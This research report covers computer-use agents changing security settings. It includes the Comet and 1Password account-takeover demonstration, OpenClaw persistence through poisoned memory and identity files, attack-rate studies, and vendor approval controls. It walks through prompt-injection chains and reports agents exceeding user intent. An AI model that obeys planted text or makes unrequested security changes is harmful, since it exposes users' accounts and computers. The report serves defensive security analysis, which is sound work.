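| Liao and colleagues | Desktop | 5 of 24 attacker's goals: adding a login key, stopping a remote-login or VPN service, deleting or locking a folder of security configuration | No password manager or online account |
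| Cao and colleagues | Desktop and browser | No separate category; 66 of 306 cases involve local commands or instructions that may include some | The list of tasks does not itemize them |
| Yang and colleagues | Desktop | 30 of 492 tasks on harmful operating-system actions | The category is wider than settings |
| Ding and colleagues | Desktop | 14 of 300 tasks on "system sabotage", some of which disable firewalls or loosen file permissions | The category also includes deleted records |
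| Cui and colleagues | Desktop, among others | 209 of 1,083 cases use forged desktop dialogs | The score covers the chosen click, not a changed setting |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Terminal | 22 of 56 attack scenarios on gaining privileges or on disabling safeguards and keeping access | The agent does not work through the screen |

Even in the first row, not all five goals are strictly settings. An added login key stays until someone removes it, but a service that an agent has stopped but not disabled normally starts again when the computer restarts, so the loss of protection may be brief.

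The few separate results on protections do not suggest that agents are especially careful with them. Sonnet 4.5 caused harm on six of the 14 sabotage tasks, and Opus 4.5 on three. Both caused harm less often on these tasks than on OS-BLIND as a whole, but 14 tasks are too few to establish a difference. The ten older models that Yang and colleagues tested completed 84.0% of the harmful operating-system actions, one of the highest figures in their study.

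None of the six studies has a category for changing a password manager's settings or an online account's recovery details. The published case involving the password manager 1Password, covered in the next section, used a browser agent. The risk for a desktop agent that clicks through a settings window therefore has to be inferred from related experiments. Changing a setting takes few steps, which suggests a higher success rate than for data theft, but password prompts and limits on administrator rights suggest a lower rate for the settings they protect. It is unclear from these studies which effect is larger.

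### Small rates and repeated exposure

Suppose an agent does what an attacker wants 0.5% of the time when it reads hostile text, a hypothetical rate far below most of those above. If it reads such text 200 times and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it never does what the attacker wants is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one successful attack is therefore about 63%.

If each attack succeeds with probability p and an agent meets n independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Here n counts only the times the agent reads hostile text, which most pages and emails do not contain. An agent that met one such text a week would take a little under four years to meet 200, while a company with many agents could meet that many in a day.

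The same arithmetic affects comparisons between experiments. Liao et al. and Ding et al. count a case as a failure if any of three runs fails, whereas Cao et al. average the runs. An agent with an independent 20% chance of failing each run would have a failure rate of 20% by averaging and 49% under the stricter rule.

Real exposures are not independent, as repeated runs of OS-BLIND show. Opus 4.5 caused harm in at least one of three runs on 48% of the 300 tasks. If every run of every task had carried the same independent risk, that risk would have been about 20%, and the agent would have caused harm in all three runs on only about two tasks. The actual number was 89, because the agent caused harm almost every time in some situations and hardly ever in others.

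An average attack success rate of 0.5% can describe very different risks. Every hostile text might work once in 200 tries, or one text in 200 might work every time and the rest never. Suppose a company runs 200 identical agents and all of them receive the same email, drawn at random from such texts. In the first case, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent fails, and probably only one or two will. In the second, there is a 99.5% chance that no agent fails and a 0.5% chance that all 200 do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but the company would need to prepare differently for each.

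An attacker who finds a text that works can send it to many people who use the same model, so the success rate may then be much higher than the rate researchers measured on a fixed set of texts. An update to the model or to a filter can lower the rate by stopping a known text everywhere at once.

The user's habits also affect many attacks in the same way. An agent that answers email every morning encounters each hostile message while doing the kind of work that made the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro so effective, whereas an agent that only summarizes the news does not. One successful attack can also make the next more likely to succeed, because a protection that the agent has switched off may still be off when another attack arrives.

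## Password managers: the published account takeover and the response to it

A password manager stores a person's logins in an encrypted collection, called a vault, and fills them in on websites. Whoever controls the vault can usually get into the email, bank and work accounts whose logins it holds, so its settings are among the most valuable on a computer. The best-documented case of an agent changing these settings comes from *PerplexedBrowser*, which the security company Zenity made public in March 2026. In a test by Zenity's researchers, a calendar invitation led a browser agent to leak a login stored in 1Password and then to give away control of the whole account.

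### Two secrets and an unlocked extension

1Password protects each account with an account password, which the user chooses, and a Secret Key, which software on the user's device generates. 1Password cannot recover the Secret Key if the user loses it. Signing in on a new device requires both, so a thief who gets the account password through a fake site still cannot open the vault. A break-in at 1Password's servers would not reveal the Secret Key.

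Neither secret protects the account much once the user has signed in. Many people use 1Password through a browser extension, an add-on that fills in logins on web pages. In the configuration that Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. While unlocked, it could sign the user in to 1Password.com, the website for viewing a vault and managing the account, without requiring the account password again.

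1Password explains in a separate advisory on this function that the sign-in page requests authentication details from the extension, which responds only if the request comes from an approved 1Password address. This check verifies only the website's address, so it cannot establish whether the user wanted to go there.

In its advice on browser security, 1Password explains that scripts on web pages cannot reach the protected part of the extension, and that the product "assumes that you trust your web browser". That assumption was fair when a browser opened only the pages its user chose, but a browser with a built-in agent may also open a page in response to text written by a stranger.

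### What the browser agent did

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, made by Perplexity. In September 2025, Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership that brought the 1Password extension into Comet, so that people could sign in more easily while the agent worked for them. Zenity Labs had already led Comet to open files on a user's computer and send their contents to an outsider, and the partnership prompted the team to try attacking the password manager.

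In both demonstrations, the attacker sent a calendar invitation containing instructions for the agent, and the user asked Comet to deal with the meeting. In the first, Comet entered the vault on 1Password.com and sent a stored username and password to the attacker. In the second, it changed the account password to one the attacker had chosen and disclosed the account's email address and Secret Key, which gave the attacker what was needed to sign in from another device. The user saw only an ordinary reply about the meeting.

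The takeover is much harder to repair than a single leaked login, where the owner can limit the damage by changing the password once they learn of the leak. It exposes every login, note and recovery code in the vault, and the owner may no longer be able to change the new account password.

Zenity Labs calls this a "zero-click" attack because the user does not have to open a link or approve anything. The name is slightly overstated, since the user must still ask the agent to handle the invitation. But people commonly delegate their calendars, and Zenity Labs adds that an email, a document or a web page could carry the same kind of instructions. The user's request also helped the attacker because it already called for some action, as in the tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

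The researchers demonstrated the attack but gave no success rate. According to The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser*, they had studied Comet's internal design and tailored their text to it. A carelessly written invitation might have failed, and theirs might not have worked in another company's browser.

### The conditions it needed

*Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) gives 1Password's view of who was exposed. Three conditions must all hold: the user has an agent that can navigate the web by itself, the agent reads content from outside the user's control, and the extension is unlocked at the time. Anyone who used Comet's agent for email or calendars with 1Password unlocked would have met all three.

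The demonstration also depended on automatic sign-in, which let the agent into 1Password.com, and on the extension filling in the current account password without asking the user. Both features worked this way under the settings at the time, so a user could be exposed without making a mistake.

The takeover also required that the account use neither multi-factor authentication nor single sign-on. Multi-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so the attacker could not have signed in even with the new password and the Secret Key. Under single sign-on, employees log in through their employer's identity system and cannot reset the password without an administrator's approval, so the attacker could not have changed it.

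Neither would have prevented the first result, because the agent read the vault in a session the user had already opened, so the attacker never had to sign in. Multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker out of the user's account, but it would not have undone the password change, so she might have found later that her own password no longer worked.

### From the report to the first changes

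Zenity Labs reported its findings to both companies on the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 3, 2025 | Zenity Labs reports the leak and the takeover to Perplexity and 1Password |
| November 4, 2025 | 1Password acknowledges the report and starts to investigate |
| November 24, 2025 | 1Password concludes that the behaviour is not a vulnerability in its product, but that the report will contribute to coming security changes |
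| December 4, 2025 | Perplexity acknowledges a vulnerability and says it is working on a fix |
| December 17, 2025 | Perplexity and Zenity meet to discuss remedies |
| January 30, 2026 | 1Password publishes its advisory and marks the report as resolved |
| February 13, 2026 | Perplexity introduces its own measures |

1Password made one of its changes before the advisory. *December 2025 at 1Password*, a monthly summary by company community manager 1P_SimonH, lists, among other extension updates, a setting that lets users turn off automatic sign-in to 1Password.com. The summary does not mention AI agents, so a Comet user who read it would have had little reason to think the setting urgent. The advisory connected the setting to AI agents about a month later. Perplexity's measures came 102 days after the report.

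### How well each remedy works

If the user turns off automatic sign-in, opening 1Password.com no longer opens the vault. This is a hard limit, a restriction that ordinary program code enforces whatever the model decides. The user has to do some extra typing as a result. Zenity Labs judges that this setting, combined with confirmation before filling, would have made the attack impossible. When it published its findings, both protections were optional and automatic sign-in was on by default.

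That default lasted until the summer of 2026. In July, a 1Password customer asked on the company's forum why automatic sign-in had disappeared (hegguardo, 2026, *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*). An employee replied that 1Password had "temporarily disabled" it and that people would have to unlock the website manually. The company's support team had told the customer that it was adding safeguards and hoped to restore the function. The notes for version 8.12.44 and the 8.12.46 beta of the extension, in 1Password's *Product updates*, do not mention its return.

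1Password therefore removed the risky default by withdrawing the function, at least temporarily. Neither reply mentions Zenity or AI agents. The researcher Guy Fischman had separately reported that, as part of the same function, the extension would answer sign-in requests from more of 1Password's own web addresses than it needed to. 1Password describes that scenario as hypothetical and narrowed the list of addresses in version 8.12.21. It is unclear whether either report contributed to the withdrawal.

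A more specific change followed on August 11, when the extension began preventing automatic sign-in to 1Password.com during Agentic Mode, according to the release notes *1Password in the browser 8.12.32* (1P_SimonH, 2026). In this mode, the extension removes its menus and prompts from any browser tab an agent is controlling, so the agent cannot click on them. Anthropic describes the mode as an automatic lockdown when an agent takes over the browser. If automatic sign-in returns, the new restriction could let people use it while blocking agents from doing so.

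The rule helps only if the extension detects that an agent is in control. 1Password documents Agentic Mode as part of its integration with Claude, and version 8.12.38 extends approved sign-in to other "supported AI agents", according to the company's *Product updates*. Its security documentation for the mode does not mention Comet. The mode may not switch on for agents outside these integrations.

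Another control, confirmation before filling, has the extension ask the user in a pop-up before it enters a login. A browser agent cannot see the pop-up, so it cannot approve its own request. Part of this control is older than the case, since 1P_SimonH (2025) announced new options for the confirmation prompt in *September 2025 at 1Password*, more than five weeks before Zenity's report. Hall and Sen describe confirmation as optional for logins. It suits a few important accounts better than all of them, because someone who signs in to thirty sites a day may soon approve every prompt without reading it.

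Hall and Sen also recommend locking the extension before browsing untrusted content. This works because a locked extension cannot fill logins. But an agent that manages email or a calendar reads untrusted content all day, and the partnership was meant to make logins available while the agent worked. A user who followed the advice strictly would lose most of the integration's benefit.

Perplexity's strongest measure lets users and companies block the agent from websites they choose. Zenity Labs prefers it to the company's other changes because it works regardless of what the agent has read, and blocking 1Password's site would have prevented the whole attack. In March 2026 the measure was off by default, and users had to add each site themselves. People who already know about the danger are the most likely to do so. Blocking password managers' own websites by default would seem to restrict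 the agent little, since it can sign in to a shop or an airline without opening the vault's page.

Perplexity had already taken that approach with files. The Decoder reports that the company used code to block the agent from accessing files on the computer, and that this block was on by default. Zenity Labs found a gap in the first version, and Perplexity shipped a second fix in February 2026. Hard limits can contain mistakes, but programmers can correct a specific mistake once someone reports it.

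Perplexity also improved its detection of prompt injection, using this attack as an example, and made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions. Zenity Labs has less trust in these changes because it expects attackers to find new wording and users to tire of confirmation requests. The attacks that still worked against Claude Opus 4.6 give some support to that doubt. But unlike a list of blocked sites, better detection can protect people who never open the settings page, on sites that nobody thought to list.

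### Who should have prevented it

Hall and Sen write that "there is no bypass of 1Password's security controls". The agent did what a signed-in user could do, and 1Password's encryption and sign-in system worked as designed. They call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" that arises when agents act on untrusted content with a user's permissions.

Zenity Labs says that the attack needed no software vulnerability and that the weakness is not specific to 1Password, although its headline is about taking over a 1Password vault. It attributes the weakness to agents that act as their user and cannot reliably separate the user's wishes from other text. Perplexity acknowledged a vulnerability on its side. The companies and the researchers agree on most of what happened and disagree mainly about who has to act on it. 1Password offers settings and explains how to use them, while Zenity Labs thinks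 that people should not need to know about the risk to be safe from it.

1Password's statement is accurate in that the extension was unlocked, the website was the real one, and the session was valid. The password change was still unauthorized by Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, because the account's owner did not want it, and 1Password's checks on the session did not cover what the owner wanted.

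There is a good case for 1Password's position, because a password manager cannot know what its user intends, and if it treated every browser action as suspect, it could hardly fill in passwords. Hall and Sen also point to limits that an agent cannot change. The extension fills a login only on the website it belongs to, handles one item at a time, and has no command for exporting a whole vault.

Those limits did little in this case. Comet went to the genuine 1Password.com, so address matching did not stop it. Limiting access to one item at a time slows the theft of individual logins, but an attacker who controls the account can open the whole vault on another device.

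The stronger objection to 1Password is that automatic sign-in removed the request for the account password on the website where that password matters most. The company then helped to put its extension in a browser where an agent could use that shortcut. People change their account password so rarely that asking them to enter the current one first, in a way an agent cannot answer, would hardly inconvenience them. Perplexity's responsibility is more direct, because its agent treated a stranger's invitation as a reason to enter a vault. But 1Password could also have stopped the attack without waiting for a better model, and its changes in July and August 2026 restrict the function the demonstration relied on.

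1Password still limits its responsibility in the same way. When it signs Claude in to websites, it acts as a credential broker, a service that fills in a password without showing it to the agent. Its documentation for this feature lists what the agent does after signing in among the "accepted risks" and leaves it to "the agent product's own safeguards".

### What is known beyond the demonstration

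None of the published accounts of the Comet case reports a victim. Zenity Labs used a vault entry that it had set up itself, and Hall and Sen describe an "attack scenario". However, the OECD's incident database classes the case as an "AI Incident" in its entry *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft*, with the explanation that it led to direct harm. The database labels that explanation as AI-generated, and the only event behind it is the researchers' demonstration. Estimates of real harm based on counts of entries in such databases can be too high if they include cases like this one.

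The demonstration covers one browser agent and one password manager. Zenity Labs argues that the problem is broader, and the reasoning does extend to any password manager whose vault opens in a signed-in browser without requiring the user to authenticate again. How vulnerable another product is depends on details such as how soon it locks and whether it asks for a password before showing or changing anything important.

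The same conditions could arise with a desktop agent if its user had approved a browser or the password manager's own app and left the vault unlocked. Some protections, such as the confirmation pop-up in this case, might then work less well. A browser agent can't click the pop-up because it appears outside the web page, but a desktop agent may see the whole screen and can click on much of it. A prompt that asks for a fingerprint, or for a password the agent does not have, would be a better barrier than one with only an "Allow" button.

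Other differences make the desktop agent harder to attack. Claude Code's version, for example, cannot click in a browser window, so it could not operate a vault on a website in this way. An attacker would also need different text, since the invitation was written for Comet. The case makes a similar takeover on the desktop plausible but does not show how often one would succeed.

### Password changes as a product feature

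Users may also want an agent to change their passwords. In June 2026, Apple (2026) announced that its Passwords app would be able to fix weak or compromised passwords "with just a tap". The app uses Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, and the Safari browser to go to each website, sign in and replace the old password with a strong one. This works only for "eligible accounts", which the announcement does not define.

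MacRumors' *Apple Passwords Can Now Automatically Fix Weak and Compromised Passwords* (2026) reports that the process runs in the background and shows its progress in a small status display. In the test version described in Tom's Guide's *iOS 27's new AI feature will automatically fix your weak passwords*, the user first opens the app with a face or fingerprint scan and then agrees to the changes. A separate prompt asks for temporary access to the verification codes the user receives.

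Apple announced the feature, but its overview of Apple Intelligence lists it as "Coming in a future software update". The page on weak passwords in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes only the manual method, in which people copy the old password, go to the website and change it themselves.

In the Comet case, an attacker chose the account, the action and the new password without the user's knowledge. With Apple's feature, the user starts the process, and the Passwords app has already identified the accounts that need attention. An agent that only replaces one password on one website also has no reason to open a calendar or send a message, so its maker can forbid both. This makes least privilege much easier to apply than it is for an agent that may receive any request.

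Some risk remains because the app still works through web pages that other people wrote, and it is signed in when it does. If it can read verification codes, a code sent to the user is no longer an independent check while the process is running. Apple's announcement describes the navigation as secure but does not explain how the app treats hostile text on a page. The user could also be locked out without an attacker if a website accepted a new password that the app then did not save.

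OpenAI's more cautious advice, to leave the final step to the user, keeps a person in control at the riskiest moment but brings back some of the tedium that makes people put off changing passwords. In an article on Apple's feature, the Freedom of the Press Foundation writer admits to strongly disliking updating every old login. Someone with twenty passwords in known data leaks is already exposed to ordinary criminals, who can try them without an AI agent. For that person, an automatic change could remove more risk than it adds if it seldom goes wrong, but Apple's announcement doesn't include a failure rate.

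## Persistence: changes that outlast the task

In the Comet demonstration, the user made a single request about a meeting, but the attacker could have kept the 1Password account long after the agent had finished. Security specialists call this persistence. In ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques, the American research non-profit MITRE defines persistence as the techniques used to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions".

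Owners cause many of those interruptions on purpose. An owner who suspects trouble restarts the computer or changes a password, and if they suspect an agent, they may close its session or uninstall it. A change can survive one of these steps and not another, so the owner needs to know which step ends it.

ATT&CK defines persistence in terms of an attacker's access. An agent that turns off a firewall may not give anyone access, and there may be no attacker, but the computer stays easier to attack until someone turns the firewall back on. The owner has to find and reverse the change, just as they would if an attacker had kept access, so it makes sense to count weakened protections as persistence too.

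A single theft of data gives the thief only what existed that day, while a changed setting can keep exposing new data. For example, a thief who copies a mailbox keeps those emails for good, and can also receive later ones by adding a forwarding rule.

An agent can leave lasting access behind without installing anything, whereas ordinary malware is an installed program that security software can search for. Adding a login key puts one more line in a list, and lengthening the screen-lock delay changes a number in a settings file. Owners sometimes want such changes, so neither looks wrong in itself.

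An agent's memory is one place where a change can last. The agent's software saves notes and supplies them to the model in later sessions, so a false note can influence the agent for months, though only when the agent is running. An open firewall stays open whether or not the agent is running, even if every note is deleted. In both cases, the model itself usually stays the same. *Persistence*, the matching entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as typical examples, but a changed setting requires neither.

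### What each kind of change survives

An attacker can use changed credentials or disclosed recovery details to sign in. ATT&CK classifies changing credentials as account manipulation, along with registering the attacker's own device for multi-factor authentication.

A standing grant lets another person or program keep acting without the owner's password. ATT&CK's examples include permission to use someone else's mailbox, keys for remote login, and apps connected through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account at another. All of these may keep working after the owner changes the password. Services differ in which grants they cancel, so the owner has to check the list of grants. An "Always allow" approval that a user gave an agent is also a standing grant.

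Weakened protections include a disabled firewall, a longer delay before the screen locks and a looser rule about who may log in remotely. These changes don't give access to any particular person, so there is no intruder's name to find in a list of users or devices.

MITRE's ATLAS has separate entries for an agent's configuration and its memory. *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to an agent's standing instructions, information sources and tool settings, including any setting that makes it ask a person before a harmful action. These changes outlast a single agent and affect every other agent that shares the configuration. *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers text that an attacker plants in the agent's memory or in one conversation. Planted memories carry over into new conversations, while text planted in a conversation affects the agent only as long as someone continues that conversation.

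| Kind of change | Closing the session | Restarting the computer | Removing the agent | Changing the password | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed credentials or disclosed recovery details | Survives | Survives | Survives | Ends the use of the old password, but a leaked recovery key may still work | Regaining the account, then replacing the password, recovery details and keys |
| Standing grants of access | Survives | Survives | Usually survives | Often survives | Revoking each grant where it is in force |
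| Weakened protections | Survives | Usually survives, though a service that was only stopped may start again | Survives | Survives | Restoring the protection, then checking whether anyone used the gap |
| Agent's configuration or memory | Survives, except for text in a single conversation | Survives | Ends, unless the files remain for another agent or a new installation | Survives | Removing whatever rewrites the files, then restoring clean copies |

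Uninstalling the agent therefore leaves most of these changes in place, although an alarmed user might well try that first. Uninstalling can even make the changes harder to undo if it deletes the only record of what the agent did.

### A leaked key and a changed password

If an agent sends a recovery key to an attacker, the leak counts as persistence for as long as the key works, even though no setting changes. ATT&CK's definition includes "any access, action, or configuration changes" that help an attacker keep a foothold, and the key will still open the account after the task ends.

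Nobody can take back a leaked key, and a search of the computer may find nothing wrong. The owner can disable the key only by replacing it, if the service allows that. Replacing it protects the account from then on, but an attacker who has already downloaded encrypted files may still be able to open them with the old key. A leak of 1Password's Secret Key alone is less serious, because the account password still protects the vault.

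A changed password can count as persistence even though the owner will notice it. ATT&CK defines persistence by whether the attacker's access survives interruptions, not by whether it stays secret, and noticing the change does not interrupt that access. The owner may also notice late, since a phone that stays signed in might not request the password for weeks. If the attacker has changed the recovery address too, password reset messages go to the attacker.

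If multi-factor authentication keeps out the attacker as well as the owner, as it could have done in the Comet case, the damage lasts but does not count as persistence, because nobody can get in and no protection has become weaker. The owner still has to look for an intruder, because the failed login looks the same whether or not the attacker has access.

### OpenClaw and its editable files

Most of the published cases involve OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. It works largely by running commands, editing files and calling online services, so it is related to the screen-operating agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell but is not typical of them. Pirch and colleagues, who studied it and three other agents, count more than 100 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical.

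OpenClaw is especially open to lasting changes because its users want it to adapt over time. It keeps its identity, rules of behaviour and memories in text files, which its software supplies to the model in every session. The agent can edit these files as it learns its owner's habits. It can also gain abilities by installing skills, which are packages of instructions that may include programs. Pirch and colleagues point out that security rules in the text files guide the model but are not enforced, so later text can override them.

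Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* shows how a single change can enable further attacks. In the scenario, an employee has connected OpenClaw to a company's Slack and Google accounts. A document with hidden instructions leads the agent to add a chat channel that the attacker controls. The channel gives the attacker standing access to the agent, which they can use to have it copy and delete files. The attacker then has the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that keeps rewriting its identity file.

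From then on, the attacker's influence persisted even after a restart or the removal of the chat channel. Zenity Labs also had the agent install an ordinary remote-control program, after which the attacker no longer needed the agent. The demonstration used only OpenClaw's intended functions and no software vulnerability. Zenity Labs gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that such a sequence is possible but not how often a hostile document would start one.

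MITRE's ATLAS team investigated four OpenClaw cases from January 25 to February 3, 2026. In two of them, the results included lasting changes to the agent (MITRE, 2026). In one, a researcher found a software flaw that a single click on a link could trigger, allowing an attacker to turn off the agent's requests for confirmation and have it run commands outside its sandbox. In the other, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant instructions that the agent would also receive in future sessions. The remaining two cases concerned control pages that owners had left open to the internet and a harmful skill that researchers had published as a test.

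The same report rates how far each technique has progressed in practice. It rates poisoned memory and changed configuration as "Demonstrated", and the compromise of agents through third-party software as "Realized", a higher rating for techniques seen in real use. MITRE published these ratings on February 9, 2026, so they don't cover later incidents.

One publicly available skill tried to change the computer itself by altering a standard configuration file so that an outsider could reach the machine (VirusTotal, 2026). VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, calls it a proof of concept and a "direct backdoor attempt". Because skills can include ordinary code, a case like this is close to ordinary malware. The owner installs a harmful package, and the attack may not depend on how the model responds.

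### How well a planted change works later

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a planted change affects a later session, which demonstrations don't show. They used a Mac Mini where OpenClaw had access to a real Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and local files, and planted false memories, false identity information or harmful skills. In nearly all cases they then opened a new session and sent a request that could lead to harm, such as a refund, a leak of private data or a deletion. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation, and they checked for outside evidence, such as an email that had arrived.

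Across four models, the average attack success rate was 24.6% when nothing had been planted. It rose to 64.3% with false identity information, 68.3% with harmful skills and 74.4% with false memories. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted best, but even its rate rose from 10.0% to between 33.1% and 55.4%. A false memory could make an unauthorized refund look like routine business, so the model had little reason to suspect the later request.

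The agents recorded between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories they were given, depending on the model. The test delivered the false information in prompts and installed the harmful skills directly, so these rates do not measure how often hostile material in an email or a web page would reach the agent. The harmful actions involved money, messages and files, not security settings.

Wang and colleagues then tried to protect the agents' memory and identity files by telling the agents to be cautious about changing them and to wait for the owner's approval. The share of harmful changes that went through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate ones fell from 100% to about 6%. The models hardly distinguished between the two and stopped making most changes of either kind. This matters less if the owner is available to approve the good changes, but the owner must then recognize a false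 memory among many true ones.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a security checklist cut the attack success rate from 89.2% to 17.5% for false memories planted as text, but only from 88.5% to 63.8% for harmful skills. The checklist depends on the model considering an action before it happens, but a program inside a skill can run without that step.

### Agents that changed the operating system

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of a screen-operating agent weakening the security of a whole computer. No attacker was involved. A user wanted a restricted account for remote login, and the agent allowed password login for the entire system, not just for that account. Someone who checked only whether the new account worked would have thought the task was complete.

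In another case, the user asked the agent to keep a log file current after a script had run. The agent left a program running in the background that kept adding to the file and could eventually have filled the disk. Such a program keeps running after the agent's session ends but, unlike the changed login rule, normally stops when the computer restarts.

To find these failures, the researchers took ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a standard test for desktop agents, and had language models reword the requests so that they still sounded natural but were more likely to be misunderstood in a harmful way. For operating system tasks, with up to ten attempts per starting point, the search produced harm from 72.5% of starting points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 81.6% with Operator, which controlled a desktop in this test. The original wording had caused no harm in five runs of each of these tasks, so the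 figures measure how easily a persistent search finds a harmful wording, not how often users would use one.

Most of the harm was easier to reverse than the changed login rule. An automatic evaluator put 8.3% of the Haiku results and 11.0% of the Operator results in its "High" category, which covers significant security weaknesses and "persistent changes that are difficult to reverse". It put another 1.8% and 2.2%, respectively, in the "Critical" category. Three people reviewed 166 of the successes the evaluator had reported with Claude models and confirmed 79.5% of them.

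In an earlier test by Jones, Severi and colleagues, before OpenAI added its mitigations, an attacker did cause a system change. Text on a web forum led Operator to change how its container, the isolated environment it ran in, handled certain file types, which let outside code run there. ATT&CK lists changing file associations as a persistence technique, but this change affected the container, not the user's computer.

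The evidence of lasting changes is limited. It includes only a few changed system settings, and the best-documented lasting attack involves an agent that works mainly through chat and commands. Most cases are tests in which researchers report what they managed to do. These tests show that agents can leave such changes behind, but they can't be used to estimate how many computers have been changed this way.

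### Why the logs are a poor guide

If an agent worked in the user's account, an owner who finds a protection turned off may not be able to tell from the log who did it, as with Operator's simulated payment. Jones, Severi and colleagues recommend attaching a cryptographic tag to everything an agent does, so that a later audit can identify which actions were the agent's.

*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that when an agent has excessive privileges, an attack looks like normal operation in the logs, so traditional intrusion detection may miss it. An agent that edits files and runs commands all day makes the range of normal activity very broad.

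Even with a log that correctly named the agent, the owner would need a record of what the agent had read, possibly in a much earlier session, to learn why it acted. Chen and colleagues distinguish the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where its cause entered the system. In Wang and colleagues' tests, these points were usually in different sessions. The record of the harmful session might contain only a routine request and a memory that looked like the agent's own note.

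OpenClaw's memory makes the cause especially hard to trace. According to MITRE, the agent stores text from web pages, commands from its user and output from skills in the same way, with no trust level or expiry date. The agent's own account of what happened is unreliable because it may be based on the false memory. In some of Wang and colleagues' tests, a hidden program destroyed the agent's working files without the agent detecting it.

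Comparing the current settings with an earlier copy is more dependable, because it reveals a change no matter who made it. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)*, part of the project's threat model, recommends integrity checks and audit logs for configuration changes. The only current protection it lists is file permissions, and it rates the remaining risk as medium because tampering "requires local access".

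That rating looks too low for an agent that reads untrusted documents. The agent already has local access, so an attacker who can mislead it does not need local access too. File permissions can block other accounts from the configuration, but they do little if the agent's own account can write to it. Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in all four agents they examined. The controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the part that processed incoming text.

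Comparison is also limited because it requires a copy from before the change, which few home users keep. It will turn up many changes that the owner made or wanted, and it cannot show that a key has leaked, because leaking a key does not change it.

### Why a backup restores only part of the damage

Restoring a computer from a backup can bring back its old firewall rules, login settings and agent memory if the backup includes them and was made before the change. A backup made after the change would also restore the bad setting. The owner may not know when the change happened, so the most recent backup is not always the right one.

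Restoring a laptop does not undo changes to online accounts, because their settings are stored on the provider's servers. An attacker's recovery address stays on the email account, and an app connected to a cloud drive stays connected. The restore may also bring back a saved password that no longer works. The owner has to correct each setting through the service, and may first have to convince the provider that the account is theirs.

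*TClone* (2026), which describes a way to copy a running desktop quickly, raises the same problem for agents that try several approaches at once. Each copy of the desktop can send messages, submit forms or call outside services, and existing desktops do not distinguish a trial action from a final one. Discarding a copy removes its windows and files but does not recall the messages it sent. Chen and colleagues include rollback among the controls for computer-use agents, but a system can roll back only what it controls.

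The order of repairs also matters. In the Zenity demonstration, a scheduled task kept writing the attacker's instructions back into the identity file, so the owner would have had to stop the agent and remove the task before restoring the file. The attacker had also installed a remote-control program, which would have let them control the computer even after the owner cleaned up the agent. Reinstalling the operating system might therefore be safer than looking for every change.

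The owner should change account passwords on a device that neither the agent nor the attacker can operate, or the new password may leak as soon as it is typed. Revoking unknown grants, ending other sessions and correcting the recovery details are as important as changing the password, because skipping any of these steps could let the attacker back in. If the agent had access to a password vault, every account in it may need the same treatment, starting with the email account that receives the reset messages for the others.

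## Asking the user: app approvals, warnings and forbidden actions

A changed setting can take hours to undo, if it can be undone at all, so the makers of computer-use agents try to get the user's agreement before the agent acts, mostly through app approvals. How much an approval protects the user depends on who gives it, what it covers, how long it lasts, and whether it is enforced as a hard limit or is only something the model has learned to respect.

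The user normally approves an app when the agent first needs it. An employer can set some permissions in advance for all its computers. Companies used to do this on Macs by sending a configuration profile that granted a program the Accessibility permission, but macOS 27 (Golden Gate) no longer allows this. An Apple engineer explains in a forum thread, *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, that companies must use a newer management system instead.

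An agent that can click on anything might approve its own request by clicking "Allow". Anthropic guards against this in Claude Code by leaving the terminal window, where the approval prompts appear, out of the screenshots. Claude Code also intercepts the Escape key, so that pressing it stops the agent and injected text can't get the agent to close a dialog with it. OpenAI doesn't allow its agent to operate the OpenAI app, where the approvals are stored.

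OpenAI's "locked use" option lets the agent keep operating a Mac after the screen has locked, while the user directs it from another device. The software covers every display and locks the Mac again if someone touches the keyboard or mouse. This keeps out passers-by, but it also means nobody is watching the screen. OpenAI advises users to stay present when a task involves account, security, privacy or network settings.

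### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's most detailed rules are in its documentation for Codex. The agent asks before it uses an app. If the user answers "Always allow", it stops asking about that app until the user removes the app from a list. *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, a hands-on review by TechFinitive, also describes a switch that lets the agent control "any app". Claude Code asks again in each session. Its prompt lists the apps Claude wants to control, any extra permissions such as clipboard access, and how many other apps will be hidden while it works.

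| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What does the user approve? | One app at a time, or any app through a general setting | One app, or several that Claude requests together |
| How long does approval last? | Indefinitely with "Always allow"; no period given for a plain approval | The current session in Claude Code |
| Which apps are off limits? | Terminals and OpenAI's own app | Trading and cryptocurrency apps by default in Cowork, plus any app on the user's blocklist |
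| Does control vary by app? | No levels described | Browsers are view-only and terminals click-only in Claude Code; most other apps allow full control |
| What about system settings? | The agent cannot log in as an administrator or approve security and privacy prompts | The user can approve System Settings after a warning |
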